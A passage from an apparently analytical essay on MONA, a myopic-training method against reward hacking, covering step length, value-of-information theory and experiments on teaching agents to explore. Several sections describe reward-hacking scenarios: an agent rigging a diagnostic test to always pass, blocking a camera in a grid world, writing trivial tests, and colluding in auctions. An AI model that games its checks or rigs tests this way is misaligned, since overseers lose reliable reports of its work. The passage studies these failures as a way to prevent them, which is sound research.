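MONA's designers don't always use such short steps. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked how the method would apply to an agent that uses a computer. Shah replied that if each action is as small as clicking a button, a step should contain perhaps 100 actions. Lindner suggested an even longer step to Filan, with an hour of work rated at a time. In an hour, a coding agent might run its tests dozens of times and read every result, and each result would end a step by the footnote's definition.

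Farquhar and colleagues also tried steps of this kind in an experiment called Auction, which they describe only in an appendix. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Under MONA, a step was a whole auction, however many rounds it took, so an agent could see its rival's bids and respond to them within the step. As the researchers expected, the myopic agents started low and bid up towards their limits. The researchers also expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to take turns winning at very low prices. Those agents sometimes tried to coordinate but always went back to competing, so the experiment couldn't show whether treating each auction as a separate step prevents collusion.

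When a step contains both an observation and the action based on it, the two share one score. Suppose the test and the fix for the crash form a single step, and the rater scores it after reading the whole transcript. Before a deduction for testing, the step scores 0.93 if the test indicates A and the agent applies fix A, and 0.86 if it indicates B and the agent applies fix B. After the deduction, the average is 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a step that applies fix A without testing. Training makes every action in the higher-scoring steps more likely, including the decision to test.

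The average is the same as before, but the rater's job was easier. The rater only had to recognise that a fix with a test result behind it was more likely to work, and nobody had to predict that the test would be useful. The agent can therefore also learn to look in places the rater would never have suggested, such as an obscure log file, provided that what it finds there makes the rest of the step visibly better.

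Longer steps also help with Byrnes's objection. If the agent buys the safety standard and completes the sensor design in the same step, the rater can judge the design. The purchase prevents a mistake if the agent didn't know the rule. If it already did, the design is no better and the agent's approval drops slightly because of the cost. Training can therefore favour useful purchases over useless ones without the rater having to know what the agent already knew, as long as the rater can recognise the better design.

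How much this helps depends on how soon an observation becomes useful. If a step has 100 actions and the observation is equally likely to come at any of them, a benefit that arrives 10 actions later falls within the same step 90% of the time, and one that arrives 80 actions later does so 20% of the time. A benefit that arrives more than 99 actions later always falls outside the step, so it depends entirely on the rater's foresight.

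Byrnes describes another way to divide the work into steps, which he learned from Karnofsky, where a step ends when the AI proposes to do something in the real world. Before that, it might think for five hours and consult a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send messages or talk to people. Looking something up in the stored copy is therefore scored as part of the proposal it leads to, while emailing a supplier is a separate step. This gives the agent many of the benefits of a long step while limiting what it can do to the world during that step.

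### What longer steps cost

Training will strengthen anything inside a step that raises the step's score. In the combined version of the crash step, the score is higher when the test returns A than when it returns B, because a result of A leaves less doubt. Suppose the agent finds a way to make the test always return A. A rater who doesn't notice will score every such step at 0.93, or 0.88 after the cost, versus an average of 0.85 for honest testing. Training will then favour the rigged test, although it succeeds only 60% of the time.

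This incentive disappears when the test and the fix are separate steps. The rater will still be too confident about the fix, but the fix's score doesn't affect the choice of test. The agent has no reason to prefer the rigged test unless it looks better than the honest one in advance.

Likewise, if the two steps of the Test-driven Development experiment had been one, with a single score for the tests and the program together, MONA would have become ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent would have had the same incentive to write trivial tests.

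Experiments in Camera Dropbox, a grid world in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera, provide some evidence about how far ahead training can look before the agent learns to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues kept the steps short and varied the training horizon, the number of steps ahead that training took into account, from 1 to 50. They describe this as closely related to changing the length of a step. Lindner told Filan that the cheating began once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the extra reward. It appeared first from starting positions where the trick took fewer moves. With noisy approval, horizons of about 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour. More noise narrowed this safe range, because training needed a longer horizon to make up for the rater's mistakes, while the trick took as many moves as before.

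*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces that experiment, notes that even an agent with a short horizon can discover cheating by accident if it earns reward immediately. A longer step gives more kinds of cheating time to earn reward before the step ends.

Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. In Lindner's recollection, the rewards were roughly +1, −10 and +100 on one path and −1, +10 and −100 on the other. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the better path by luck. An agent that counts the first two takes the worse path and gets −91 instead of 91. The example leaves out approval for what lies beyond the horizon, which a good rater could use to warn the agent about the −100. Still, a designer can't assume that a somewhat longer step will do better than a short one.

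Lindner advised Filan to choose the largest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He would determine the step's size partly by thinking through possible threats and partly by testing how well the raters judge work of different lengths. Farquhar and colleagues also want the step to be small enough for the designers to evaluate accurately, and warn that this may be a severe restriction for strongly superhuman systems.

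Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both changes the world and provides information. Their robot learns that a corridor is a dead end by crashing into the wall. Likewise, running a test suite executes code, which may delete files or send messages. Designers therefore can't simply let a step include any number of information-gathering actions and end it whenever the agent changes something. To allow many such actions in one step, they have to restrict the side effects, for instance by running the tests on an isolated copy of the program.

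## Choosing what to find out

An agent repairing a program could run the whole test suite, read the logs, print a variable, look up the documentation or ask the program's author. It can't do all of these, so the rater has to score some observations above others without knowing what any of them will show. To do this, the rater has to know what the agent is trying to decide, which results would change the decision, and how likely those results are. Sometimes the rater also has to recognize that an observation that reveals nothing by itself will make a later one useful.

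### Informative and useful observations

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Ronald Howard, an engineer, set out the theory in 1966. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give a formula in terms of losses, which becomes the following in terms of gains:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(e)=\sum_o P(o\mid h,e)\,\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d,\theta)\mid h,e,o]\;-\;\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d,\theta)\mid h]$$

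Here *e* is the action that makes the observation, *o* is its result, *d* is the decision that follows, and *u*(*d*, θ) is the value of that decision if the hidden feature is θ. The decision can depend on the result in the first term, but must be the same for every result in the second. Before subtracting any penalty for looking, the value of an observation is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it saw. For the crash with two possible causes, the test raised the chance of success from 60% to 90%, so it was worth 0.30, before subtracting a penalty of 0.05 for running it.

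Expected information gain measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty, whether or not any decision depends on it. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of possibility *k*. Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit, and a known fact has an entropy of zero. The information gain of an observation is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards.

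An observation's expected value and the number of bits it yields can rank observations very differently. Suppose an agent is considering deleting an old copy of a database, which would save storage worth 1. There is a 1% chance that the backup is corrupt, in which case deleting the copy would cause a net loss of 50. Deleting without checking is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 on average, and keeping the copy is worth 0. If the agent checks the backup first and deletes the copy only when the backup is sound, it gains 0.99 on average. The check is therefore worth 0.50, although it yields only 0.08 bits because its result is almost certain in advance. Finding out which of two equally likely machines holds the copy yields a full bit, but is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing either way.

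A rater who approves whatever reduces uncertainty most can waste many steps. Golovin and colleagues describe a case equivalent to a machine with, say, 100 components, exactly one of which is broken. Each test checks one component, and the decision depends only on whether component 100 is broken. A standard method, generalized binary search, picks the test expected to rule out the most possibilities. All 100 tests are equally good by that standard, so the method may check the components in order and take about 50 tests on average. A rater who keeps the decision in mind would approve checking component 100 first.

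### When the best next test is nearly enough

Even a rater who understands the decision may have trouble comparing whole sequences of observations. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) notes that finding the most informative set of observations is computationally intractable in general, even in some networks where calculating the probabilities is easy. People therefore often use a greedy rule, in which they make the single most informative observation, look at the result and repeat. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces this rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Where the rule works, the rater's job is much easier, because they only have to compare options for the next observation.

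Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that the greedy rule is nearly optimal when observations have diminishing returns. Let Δ(*e* | *h*) be the expected increase in value from making observation *e* after history *h*. The problem is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e\mid h)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid h')$$

whenever *h′* contains everything in *h* and possibly more. In other words, no observation becomes more useful in expectation because of what the agent has already seen. The proof also requires that Δ is never negative. One of their examples is placing sensors that sometimes fail, where each new sensor adds less coverage when more working sensors are already in place.

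Under these conditions, a greedy policy that makes *k* observations achieves on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best policy that makes *k* observations. At any point, making the best policy's *k* observations would close the gap between the current value and the best policy's value. Because returns diminish, the greedy choice closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap on average. After *k* observations, at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

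The rule often does better than this worst case. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) uses it to choose which feature of a case to look up next before making a prediction, and reports good performance on many real datasets.

The theorem also covers raters who make mistakes, as real ones do. If the rater always prefers an observation at least half as good as the best one, the guarantee falls to 39%. Allowing the agent twice as many observations brings it back to 63%. So when observations have diminishing returns, the agent can make up for mediocre choices by making more observations.

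However, the conditions exclude many cases. Golovin and Krause assume that the chooser knows the probabilities, at least approximately, and that looking doesn't change the hidden facts. Every observation must also be available from the start, and observations must not complement each other, though they often do.

### Two coins

Suppose someone flips two fair coins and covers them, and the agent has to say whether they match. If it looks at the first coin and sees heads, the second is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the chance of a match is still 50%. Either coin alone gives zero bits about whether they match, but both together give one bit, which settles the question. Krause and Guestrin use this example to show that information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns, since looking at the second coin gives more information after the agent has seen the first than before.

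A greedy chooser would rate both observations as worthless, so it would guess or choose any other test that gave a slight hint. The same failure can occur when the coins aren't both fair. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, looking at the first gives about 0.03 bits of information, and a greedy chooser would still pick a test that gives 0.04. Similar pairs occur in ordinary programming. If two services exchange dates and an error depends on whether they use the same format, reading one service's settings may reveal nothing about the error until the agent also reads the other's.

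A rater who foresees the second look avoids this difficulty. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the score and each look subtracts 0.05. Guessing immediately scores 0.50, while looking at the first coin scores 0.90, because the rater expects the agent to look at the second coin and then answer correctly. After the first look, looking at the second coin scores 0.95 and guessing still scores 0.50. Although each score trains only one choice, the agent learns to look at both coins.

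The greedy rule can be far more wasteful than this example suggests. Golovin and colleagues construct a family of cases, one of which is equivalent to a machine with 1,024 equally likely faults. Ten lights show the number of the fault in binary, but a hidden switch may have inverted all of them. Neither checking the switch nor reading one light reveals anything about the fault on its own, but checking the switch and then reading all ten lights identifies it in 11 tests. The agent can also open components one at a time, which gives a little information immediately. A greedy agent therefore opens components and needs about 512 tests on average, whether it maximises information gain or value of information.

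They also show that a different score can help. It rates a test by how well it eliminates combinations of a fault and a switch position, giving weight to pairs of combinations that involve different faults. Checking the switch eliminates half of the combinations, so it scores well immediately. The cost of this method exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, if all are equally likely. So once someone has worked out what to score, a rater can sometimes judge tests one at a time even when the tests complement each other.

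Their experiments included simulated people whose choices between lotteries followed one of four economic theories. Each method chose questions to find out which theory a person followed. When answers were noisy and the theories' parameters were fixed, greedily maximising value of information did significantly worse than asking random questions, while information gain did better than random. Value of information probably did worse because one answer seldom changes which theory looks best, so questions that would be useful in combination score low. A rater who considers only whether a result would change the decision could make the same mistake.

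### Building the instrument first

Some useful steps produce no observations themselves but make new ones possible, such as building a microscope to study cells. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, study this problem for systems that choose scientific experiments. They define a class of short-sighted rules that score an action only by its cost and the observations it could lead to within the next *d* steps. Under these rules, more information never lowers an action's score, and an action that gives some information always beats one that gives none, regardless of cost. One such rule is to choose the action with the greatest expected information gain per unit of cost.

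The paper's theoretical example has one hidden yes-or-no fact. A weak probe gives the right answer slightly more than half the time, and a precise probe is always right. Each costs 1, but the precise probe becomes available only after the agent has built a chain of *d* + 1 tools, one after another. At the start, this is too far ahead for the chooser to consider, so building the first tool appears to have a cost and no benefit, and the chooser prefers the weak probe. Because it never builds the first tool, it never gets close enough to the precise probe for the tools to look worthwhile.

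Suppose the chooser looks one step ahead, two tools cost 3 each, and the weak probe is right 51% of the time. Building both tools and using the precise probe costs 7, while reaching 95% confidence with the weak probe takes about 3,300 uses on average. The ratio between these costs grows without limit as the weak probe becomes less reliable. A chooser that looked far enough ahead would solve this case, but however far it looked, it would fail on some longer chain.

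Hassoon and Dredze tested the idea on simulated circuits whose inner parts can be measured accurately only with tools. Measurements from outside give only weak information about the inner parts. Their planner, CG-Plan, estimates the remaining cost of answering the question, including the cost of any tools needed. On 100 circuits that required two tools, with a budget of 30, CG-Plan always reached the required confidence and gave the right answer, at an average cost of 9.2. The greedy information chooser never built a tool and failed on all 100.

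The result depended on how faint the trace was. The greedy chooser succeeded in 41% of circuits when the researchers doubled the trace's strength, and in all of them when they quadrupled it. Looking further ahead helped only when the chooser could look past the whole chain of tools. With a budget of 300, a chooser that took a random action 10% of the time solved every circuit with the original trace, but it used up 11 to 19 times as much budget as CG-Plan did. With a trace a quarter as strong, it failed every time.

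They also removed parts of CG-Plan's estimate to see which ones mattered. The table shows how many of the 20 circuits each version solved, and the average cost for versions that solved all 20.

| What the planner took into account | Faint trace | Strong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, measurements and whether tools were needed | 20, cost 9.2 | 20, cost 4.1 |
| Tools and measurements, but not whether tools were needed | 20, cost 9.2 | 20, cost 9.2 |
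| Tools only | 0 | 1 |
| Measurements only | 0 | 20, cost 4.1 |

The planner that considered only tools did build the right ones, but then wasted its budget on uninformative measurements. A rater could fail in the same way by approving good preparation without knowing how to use it. A rater could also waste money by approving preparation for a question the agent could answer directly.

These experiments demonstrate the mechanism convincingly, but only in circuits designed to have it. Hassoon and Dredze say they haven't shown that long chains of this kind are common in real science. They also note that a language model's judgement of an experiment may fall outside their class of choosers, because the model may have learned to favour building useful tools.

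### Two meanings of "myopic"

Researchers use "myopic" for both MONA's training and choosers like these, but in different senses. Myopic training only keeps later scores from affecting earlier steps, whereas a myopic choice of experiments ignores what an experiment will make possible later. A MONA agent can therefore still learn to build the microscope, because a rater who knows what the tools are for can give building the first one a high score immediately.

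In the example with two tools, the rater could score each opening action by the total cost it should lead to, which is 7 for building the first tool and about 3,300 for relying on the weak probe. Training compares only these two scores and still favours building the tool. The theorem about short-sighted choosers doesn't apply to this agent, because the rater's scores reflect later tools and measurements, however many steps away they are.

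Approval may have an advantage over outcome reward here. An agent trained only on final results has to complete the whole chain in some episodes before training can strengthen the first step. A rater who approves of the first step can reward it the first time the agent tries it, even if the agent has never built the second tool.

But approval can also produce the short-sighted behaviour that Hassoon and Dredze describe. Designers might replace the rater's judgement with a score for the information gained in each step, because a program can calculate it. An agent trained on that score would learn to take weak measurements indefinitely.

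### Knowing which experiment would be decisive

All of this assumes the rater knows what the tools are for. The researchers gave CG-Plan the same knowledge, in a complete list of the tools each measurement required. They acknowledge that in real research nobody may know which instrument would make a quantity measurable, and that an incorrect list can make the estimated cost too high or too low.

Suppose a program slows down after running for several hours. The agent proposes to spend a day building a tool that records all the requests the program receives and replays them at high speed. The tool would reproduce the slowdown in minutes, so the agent could try many repairs in an afternoon. A rater who understands this will approve the work, but another rater may see a day without progress and prefer to have the agent read more logs. The second rater's mistake is planning ignorance, even though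 the plan is only for finding something out. The agent can't correct the mistake by observing the replay, because it will never build the tool.

As with other observations, the rater needs less foresight if the agent builds the tool and uses it within one step. The agent can also explain why the tool would help. In the case of the machine with the inverted lights, someone who would never have thought of checking the switch could understand in a minute why the agent should check it. But in a long research project, a rater may have no good way to judge whether the explanation is right.

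A rater doesn't need to know the answer to a question if the agent can find it by observation, but the rater still needs to know how people find such answers. Approval should therefore work best for familiar methods, such as running tests or consulting documentation, which raters know from many earlier tasks to be useful. It should work less well when progress depends on an instrument or a kind of experiment that nobody has tried.

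### The cost of looking

A rater also has to weigh the resources an observation uses and its other effects. Hassoon and Dredze use a single number to represent money, time, computation, staff effort, risk and regulatory burden, but say that practical systems may need separate limits for different resources. A separate limit seems especially sensible for harm, because a rater who subtracts harm from the value of the information could approve breaking into a server to get a valuable enough secret.

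*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) assumes that every action changes the environment and has an agent learn from the changes its actions cause. The assumption is too strong for reading a local file, but it fits many other ways of gathering information. A heavy database query can slow down a shop's website, and asking customers whether they plan to cancel may give some of them the idea. In the second case, the question also changes the plans the agent wanted to measure, so the guarantee for greedy choice no longer holds. Information gain includes no penalty for these effects unless someone adds one.

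## Whether step approval can teach an agent to explore and to use what it finds

An observation helps an agent only if the agent knows how to use it. In the example of the crashing program, the agent had to learn to run the diagnostic test and then apply the fix the test indicated. Harder tasks also require deciding when to stop looking and how to interpret conflicting results. A rater could in principle approve all of these choices. Whether that approval would teach an agent to explore well is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments used some other training signal. What they show about approval depends on the information in that signal, because a score based on later results, or on an answer hidden from the agent, contains information that a rater reading the history doesn't have.

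### Models that nobody trained to explore

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested existing models, without further training, on slot-machine problems called multi-armed bandits. In the harder version, the model chose among five buttons 100 times. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. Before each choice, the prompt gave the model the history so far.

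In 5 of 10 runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run. A greedy rule that always presses the button with the best average so far failed this way about as often, in 48% of runs, while two standard bandit algorithms failed in 1% and 2%. The failure doesn't correct itself, because a model that has stopped pressing the best button gets no more evidence that the button is the best. With some other prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often and never acting on what it had seen. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

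Only GPT-4 avoided both failures, and only with one prompt, which hinted that it should explore, gave it a table of the number of presses and average payout for each button, and repeatedly told it to reason before answering. In a longer test with 200 presses, this version neglected the best button in 3% of 40 runs. When the researchers replaced the table with a raw list of past presses, the figure rose to 12%. The list contained the same information, so part of GPT-4's difficulty was drawing conclusions from its own history.

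These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they suggest a way to build a rater. A frozen copy of the agent with the same prompt would probably approve the same premature choices. Designers could instead give the copy the table, the hint and time to reason, while the agent sees only the raw list. The rater's scores should then be better than the agent's own judgement, even though the rater has no facts that the agent lacks.

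Over runs this short, payouts were a poor measure of how well an agent explored. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had a higher median payout than either standard algorithm, even though half of its runs neglected the best button. Training on payouts would therefore need many runs, or longer ones, to penalise a failure to explore. A rater who knows why neglecting a button is a mistake can penalise it the first time it happens.

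### Copying a rule that explores well

One of the two standard algorithms is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). It takes each button's average payout, adds a bonus that is larger for buttons it has pressed less often, and presses the button with the highest total. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Nie and others made language models much better at bandits by fine-tuning them on runs generated by algorithms such as UCB.

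Training a model to copy UCB's choices is close to training it on approval from a rater who lacks facts but knows how to find them. UCB chooses using only the history, without access to the odds, and copying its choices gives a press no credit for later payouts. If the training had let the model make its own choices and scored each one by UCB's totals, it would have been step approval, with the past payouts as observations.

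So there is little reason to doubt that approval can teach an agent to explore in bandits, where statisticians already know how to do it. Tajwar and colleagues object that most tasks have no known algorithm to copy. A human rater may still have a rough idea of which questions are worth asking, but experiments that copy UCB can't show how much a rough idea would help.

### Labels from someone who knows the answer

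In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a model to explore without giving any action credit for later rewards. They generated many five-armed bandits with random average payouts and a record of past plays for each. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, learned to predict the best arm from the record, using labels from a program that knew the true payouts.

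The researchers then fixed the weights and let the transformer play new bandits, starting with an empty record. At each turn it assigned each arm a probability of being the best, picked an arm at random according to those probabilities, and added the result to its record. Over 500 plays it did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, the other standard algorithm, although nobody had trained it to explore.

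The transformer explored because its predictions were uncertain. After a short record, any of several arms might be the best, so the transformer learned to divide its probability among them. It then picked an arm at random according to those probabilities, so it tried each arm as often as that arm was likely to be the best. As the record grew, the probabilities concentrated on one arm. Thompson sampling works in the same way, and Lee and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the transformer has learned the probabilities exactly and the choices in the records didn't depend on hidden knowledge of the task.

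But this only works when the agent can learn by trying out possible answers. Pressing a button earns money and provides information, whereas the diagnostic test for the crash only provides information. Someone who knew the cause of the crash would label the right fix as the correct step, and never the test. With cause A behind 60% of crashes, the transformer would learn to apply fix A 60% of the time and fix B 40% of the time, and would succeed in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Testing first is worth 0.85, but the agent wouldn't learn to do it from any number of such labels. It would learn to do it from the scores of a rater who doesn't know the cause.

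The exploration also depended on training the agent to predict the labels instead of rewarding it for matching them. If myopic training gave the agent 1 point whenever it picked the arm that the informed program had labelled, the agent would earn the most by always picking the arm most likely to be the best. It would therefore stop exploring too soon. If designers use approval as a reward, the rater has to score actions based only on what the agent knows, because telling the rater the answer makes the scores worse.

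Lee and colleagues also compared their method with training on outcomes. In a task called Dark Room, an agent has to find a hidden goal in a 10 × 10 grid and gets a reward only when it is there. On goals not seen in training, their transformer reached a higher final return than RL², an earlier method that trains an agent on its total reward. The comparison unfairly favored the transformer, because its labels came from a policy that knew where the goal was. The results were about as good in another version, where the labels came from agents that the researchers had trained separately on each goal by reinforcement learning. Outcomes had therefore shaped those labels, although the transformer itself was never trained on outcomes.

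One of their results is more encouraging for approval. In some bandits, the payouts of different arms followed a common hidden pattern. The training histories came from Thompson sampling, which ignored the pattern, but the transformer learned to use it and did nearly as well as an algorithm that knew the pattern in advance. Good labels can teach an agent to explore better than the algorithm that produced its training histories.

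### Choosing between the expert's action and the model's own

A language model can also learn to judge actions before it learns to take them. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with successful expert demonstrations and had the original model suggest its own next action at each point. They showed the model both actions in random order and asked which was better. The model could reason in any way. It received 1 point for choosing the expert's action and at most 0.1 for choosing the other, and it lost 0.5 if it didn't mark its answer properly.

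This training stage is myopic. In the next stage, the model learned to produce actions by imitating the same demonstrations. The researchers used three sets of text-based tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation: household chores in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and science experiments in ScienceWorld. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as success rates in percent for ALFWorld and WebShop and average scores out of 100 for ScienceWorld.

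| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to reason | 50 | 39 | 16 | 19 |
| Judging actions only | 62 | 59 | 22 | 30 |
| Imitation only | 86 | 80 | 28 | 22 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 85 | 79 | 31 | 22 |
| Judging actions, then imitation | 90 | 84 | 32 | 33 |

Training was equally long in the last two rows, so the extra stage's benefit didn't come only from more training. The advantage in WebShop is too small to mean much. In ScienceWorld it is large, and the model did better when trained only to judge actions than when trained only to imitate them. A second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, also improved in every setting when the judging stage came before imitation. Reinforcement learning afterward raised both models' scores further.

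Liu and colleagues also describe a household task in which the model trained only by imitation repeated a failed action until the episode ended. The model trained through all the stages identified why the action had failed and tried something else. An approval-trained agent needs to use observations in this way, but one transcript is weak evidence. A test on 400 held-out pairs of actions gives better evidence that the reasoning mattered. After the judging stage, the model chose the expert's action 87% of the time when it could reason first, and 81% when it had to answer without reasoning.

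The researchers assumed that the expert was right and used only demonstrations that had succeeded, so the labels depended on outcomes rather than on a rater's predictions of how useful each action would be. But the same procedure would work with a rater choosing the better of the two actions, and it would then be a form of step approval. The results make it plausible that a model can become a better agent by learning to judge single steps, though it is unknown how much worse a rater's labels would be.

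Demonstrations can have the same flaw as the labels for the crash. They teach a model to search only if the expert had to search too. An expert who already knows which cupboard contains the mug goes straight to it, so the demonstration contains no search for the model to learn from.

### Step scores computed from a known answer

Some step scores look like approval but depend on an answer key. For example, the designers of an agent that answers questions by searching the web might already know the right answers. They could then score each search by how much it raised the probability the agent assigns to the right answer.

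In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues rule out such "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes" for MONA. The search score depends on both the search results and the right answer, and a rater who scores the search before it runs knows neither.

The mathematics shows what the answer key contributes. Let θ be the right answer, *h* the history before the search and *o* what the search returns. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the average score, measured in bits, is

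$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,o}\big[\log_2 p(\theta\mid h,o)-\log_2 p(\theta\mid h)\big]=H(\theta\mid h)-\mathbb{E}_o\big[H(\theta\mid h,o)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected information gain of the search. Over many questions, the agent therefore learns from the answer key which searches tend to be informative, even if no person could have predicted them. If an agent learns to search well this way, that is evidence that the skill can be learned, but not that raters know enough to teach it.

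Myopic training on this score would also fail where greedy information gain fails. With the two covered coins, for example, the first look would score zero. Designers could fix this by crediting the first look with the second look's score, but that would bring back outcome credit.

### Rewarding whole episodes

Tajwar and colleagues explicitly trained on outcomes. They built ten groups of text-based tasks in which the agent has to uncover hidden information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit. The agent, a fairly small language model called Llama 3.1 8B, usually made 20 attempts at each training task. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts, then trained it to make the better attempt in each pair more likely and the worse one less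 likely. This method credited every action in a winning attempt, whether or not the action had helped.

Training on about 22,500 attempts raised the success rate, averaged over the ten groups, by 47% of its original value. The trained model also needed fewer turns. To find out whether it had learned a general skill, the researchers left one group out of training at a time and tested the model on that group. On the bandit, the share of attempts that identified the best arm after 20 plays rose from 42% to 62%. The test used a single bandit, so the gain may not carry over to other bandits. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the model barely improved.

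Exploring thus seems to be partly a general skill that outcome reward can teach. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needed outcome reward to learn it. In many of these games, a rater could judge each move without knowing the secret. In twenty questions, for example, someone who has read the answers so far can usually tell a good next question from a bad one.

Approval might even be a clearer signal than winning here. Suppose there are eight equally likely secrets. A question that splits them into two groups of four always leaves four possibilities. Asking "Is it an apple?" usually leaves seven, but it wins at once if the secret is "apple". Since the researchers compared attempts at the same secret, the attempt with the worse question would win when the secret was "apple". Training on wins has to average over many secrets before the better question comes out ahead, whereas a rater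 who doesn't know the secret can prefer that question every time.

Outcome reward also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method would do worse with a weaker starting model, because it only reinforces good behaviour that the model produces within a limited number of attempts. Even in these games, they had to guard against reward hacking, because the software running a game sometimes marked a failed attempt as a success. They used a second program or language model to check the results and removed such attempts.

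### Improving with frozen weights

An agent can also improve at a kind of task by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*, Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues (2026) had one model carry out tasks using a collection of notes, while another read the attempts and their scores and edited the notes. The editor could also search Wikipedia and browse the web. The tasks included holding conversations about health and translating English into five languages that the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled poorly. For each of these, the researchers used only 128 examples for training and 64 for checking the notes.

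In the usual version of this method, the editor repeatedly revises a single set of notes. Giving that editor web access made the translations worse in four of the five languages. The score for Chokwe, a Bantu language, fell from 24.5 to 18.2, almost as low as with no notes. In a preliminary study of the same language, the score fell sharply after an edit that added only about 200 tokens, or word fragments, and more than a hundred further rounds of editing didn't restore it. Health scores fell slightly too, from 0.463 to 0.448. The paper reports a similar drop on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, from 6.2% to 5.4% correct. That drop looks like an arithmetic error, since the five subject scores the paper lists average 6.5%.

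The researchers then had the editor try several revisions at a time, tested each revision on the validation examples, and kept the best ones, including the previous best if no revision had improved on it. With this change, access to the web gave the highest scores of any version in all five languages and raised the health score to 0.503. The notes also helped a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had not helped write them. Its score for Magahi, another of the languages, rose from 42.8 to 52.1, so the notes contained useful knowledge and not just tricks that suited one model.

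All of this relied on outcome scores. The editor used scores based on reference translations or doctors' criteria to find what had gone wrong, and validation scores determined which notes were kept. Looking things up was harmful until good information was separated from bad, which here was done with the scores. A rater who can't read Chokwe couldn't tell good information from bad by reading the notes.

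Such a rater could still approve a step that tests new notes on the validation examples before the agent adopts them. The agent would then observe the scores during the episode, and the rater would only have to know that testing is sensible. This assumes that the agent has examples with known answers. Testing also lets the agent revise its work repeatedly against a score it can see, which may lead it to exploit flaws in that score.

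### Agents trained on approval

The MONA experiments trained agents on step approval but hardly tested exploration. Auction came closest to testing it, since an agent could learn about its rival's hidden limit from the rival's bids. But because each step was a whole auction, the agent could learn from the result how to respond to bids, without a rater judging in advance which bids would be informative.

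Farquhar and colleagues write that they could have used longer episodes with language models, but that it was too hard to design ones in which reward hacking was easy to see. A reader commenting on the post asked for tests on tasks that didn't invite reward hacking. A member of the team replied that they had tried more realistic settings early on, but had difficulty getting ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all, a problem unrelated to MONA. The team member expected this to have become easier since then, but said that the core team had moved on to other projects.

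Another reader asked whether the rating model might as well choose the actions itself. Training would be pointless if an approval-trained agent only learned to do what its rater would have done. The reply was that true performance rose during training in both Test-driven Development and Loan Application, so the agent became better than the model it started as. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the agent's prompt in Test-driven Development had made it a worse programmer than the rater, and because part of the reward in both experiments, according to the reply, came from sources other than a model's judgement, such as whether the program passed its tests or the loan decision was correct.

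The games that Tajwar and colleagues built would suit a more direct test. A rater could see the agent's full history but not the secret, and score each question or guess before the answer arrives. One copy of the model would train only on these scores, with each step earning no credit for later scores, and another would train on whether it won. Researchers could then compare the two copies on groups of games that neither had trained on.

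Such a test could also show what causes any loss in performance. In Wordle, a program can rate each guess without using the answer, by calculating how many words the guess is likely to rule out. If the approval-trained copy kept up when the program rated its guesses but fell behind when an ordinary rater did, the ordinary rater's poor judgement of guesses would be the cause. If it fell behind even with the program, either the program's scores undervalue guesses that are useful only in combination, or step-by-step training is a worse way to learn the skill. Scoring each guess by how many more guesses the game should take would help to tell these apart, because that score includes the value of combinations.

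## When observed results become outcome reward again

Suppose a repair agent changes a program, runs the tests and sees every test pass. The agent can use that result to decide what to do next. The rater can see it before scoring the step that produced it. Raters can study the whole episode afterwards and score later episodes differently. Or the agent can treat the share of passing tests as its score and keep trying until that share rises. These uses create different incentives, even though training is myopic in all four.

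| How the result acts | Which steps get credit for it | What the agent gains by doing |
|---|---|---|
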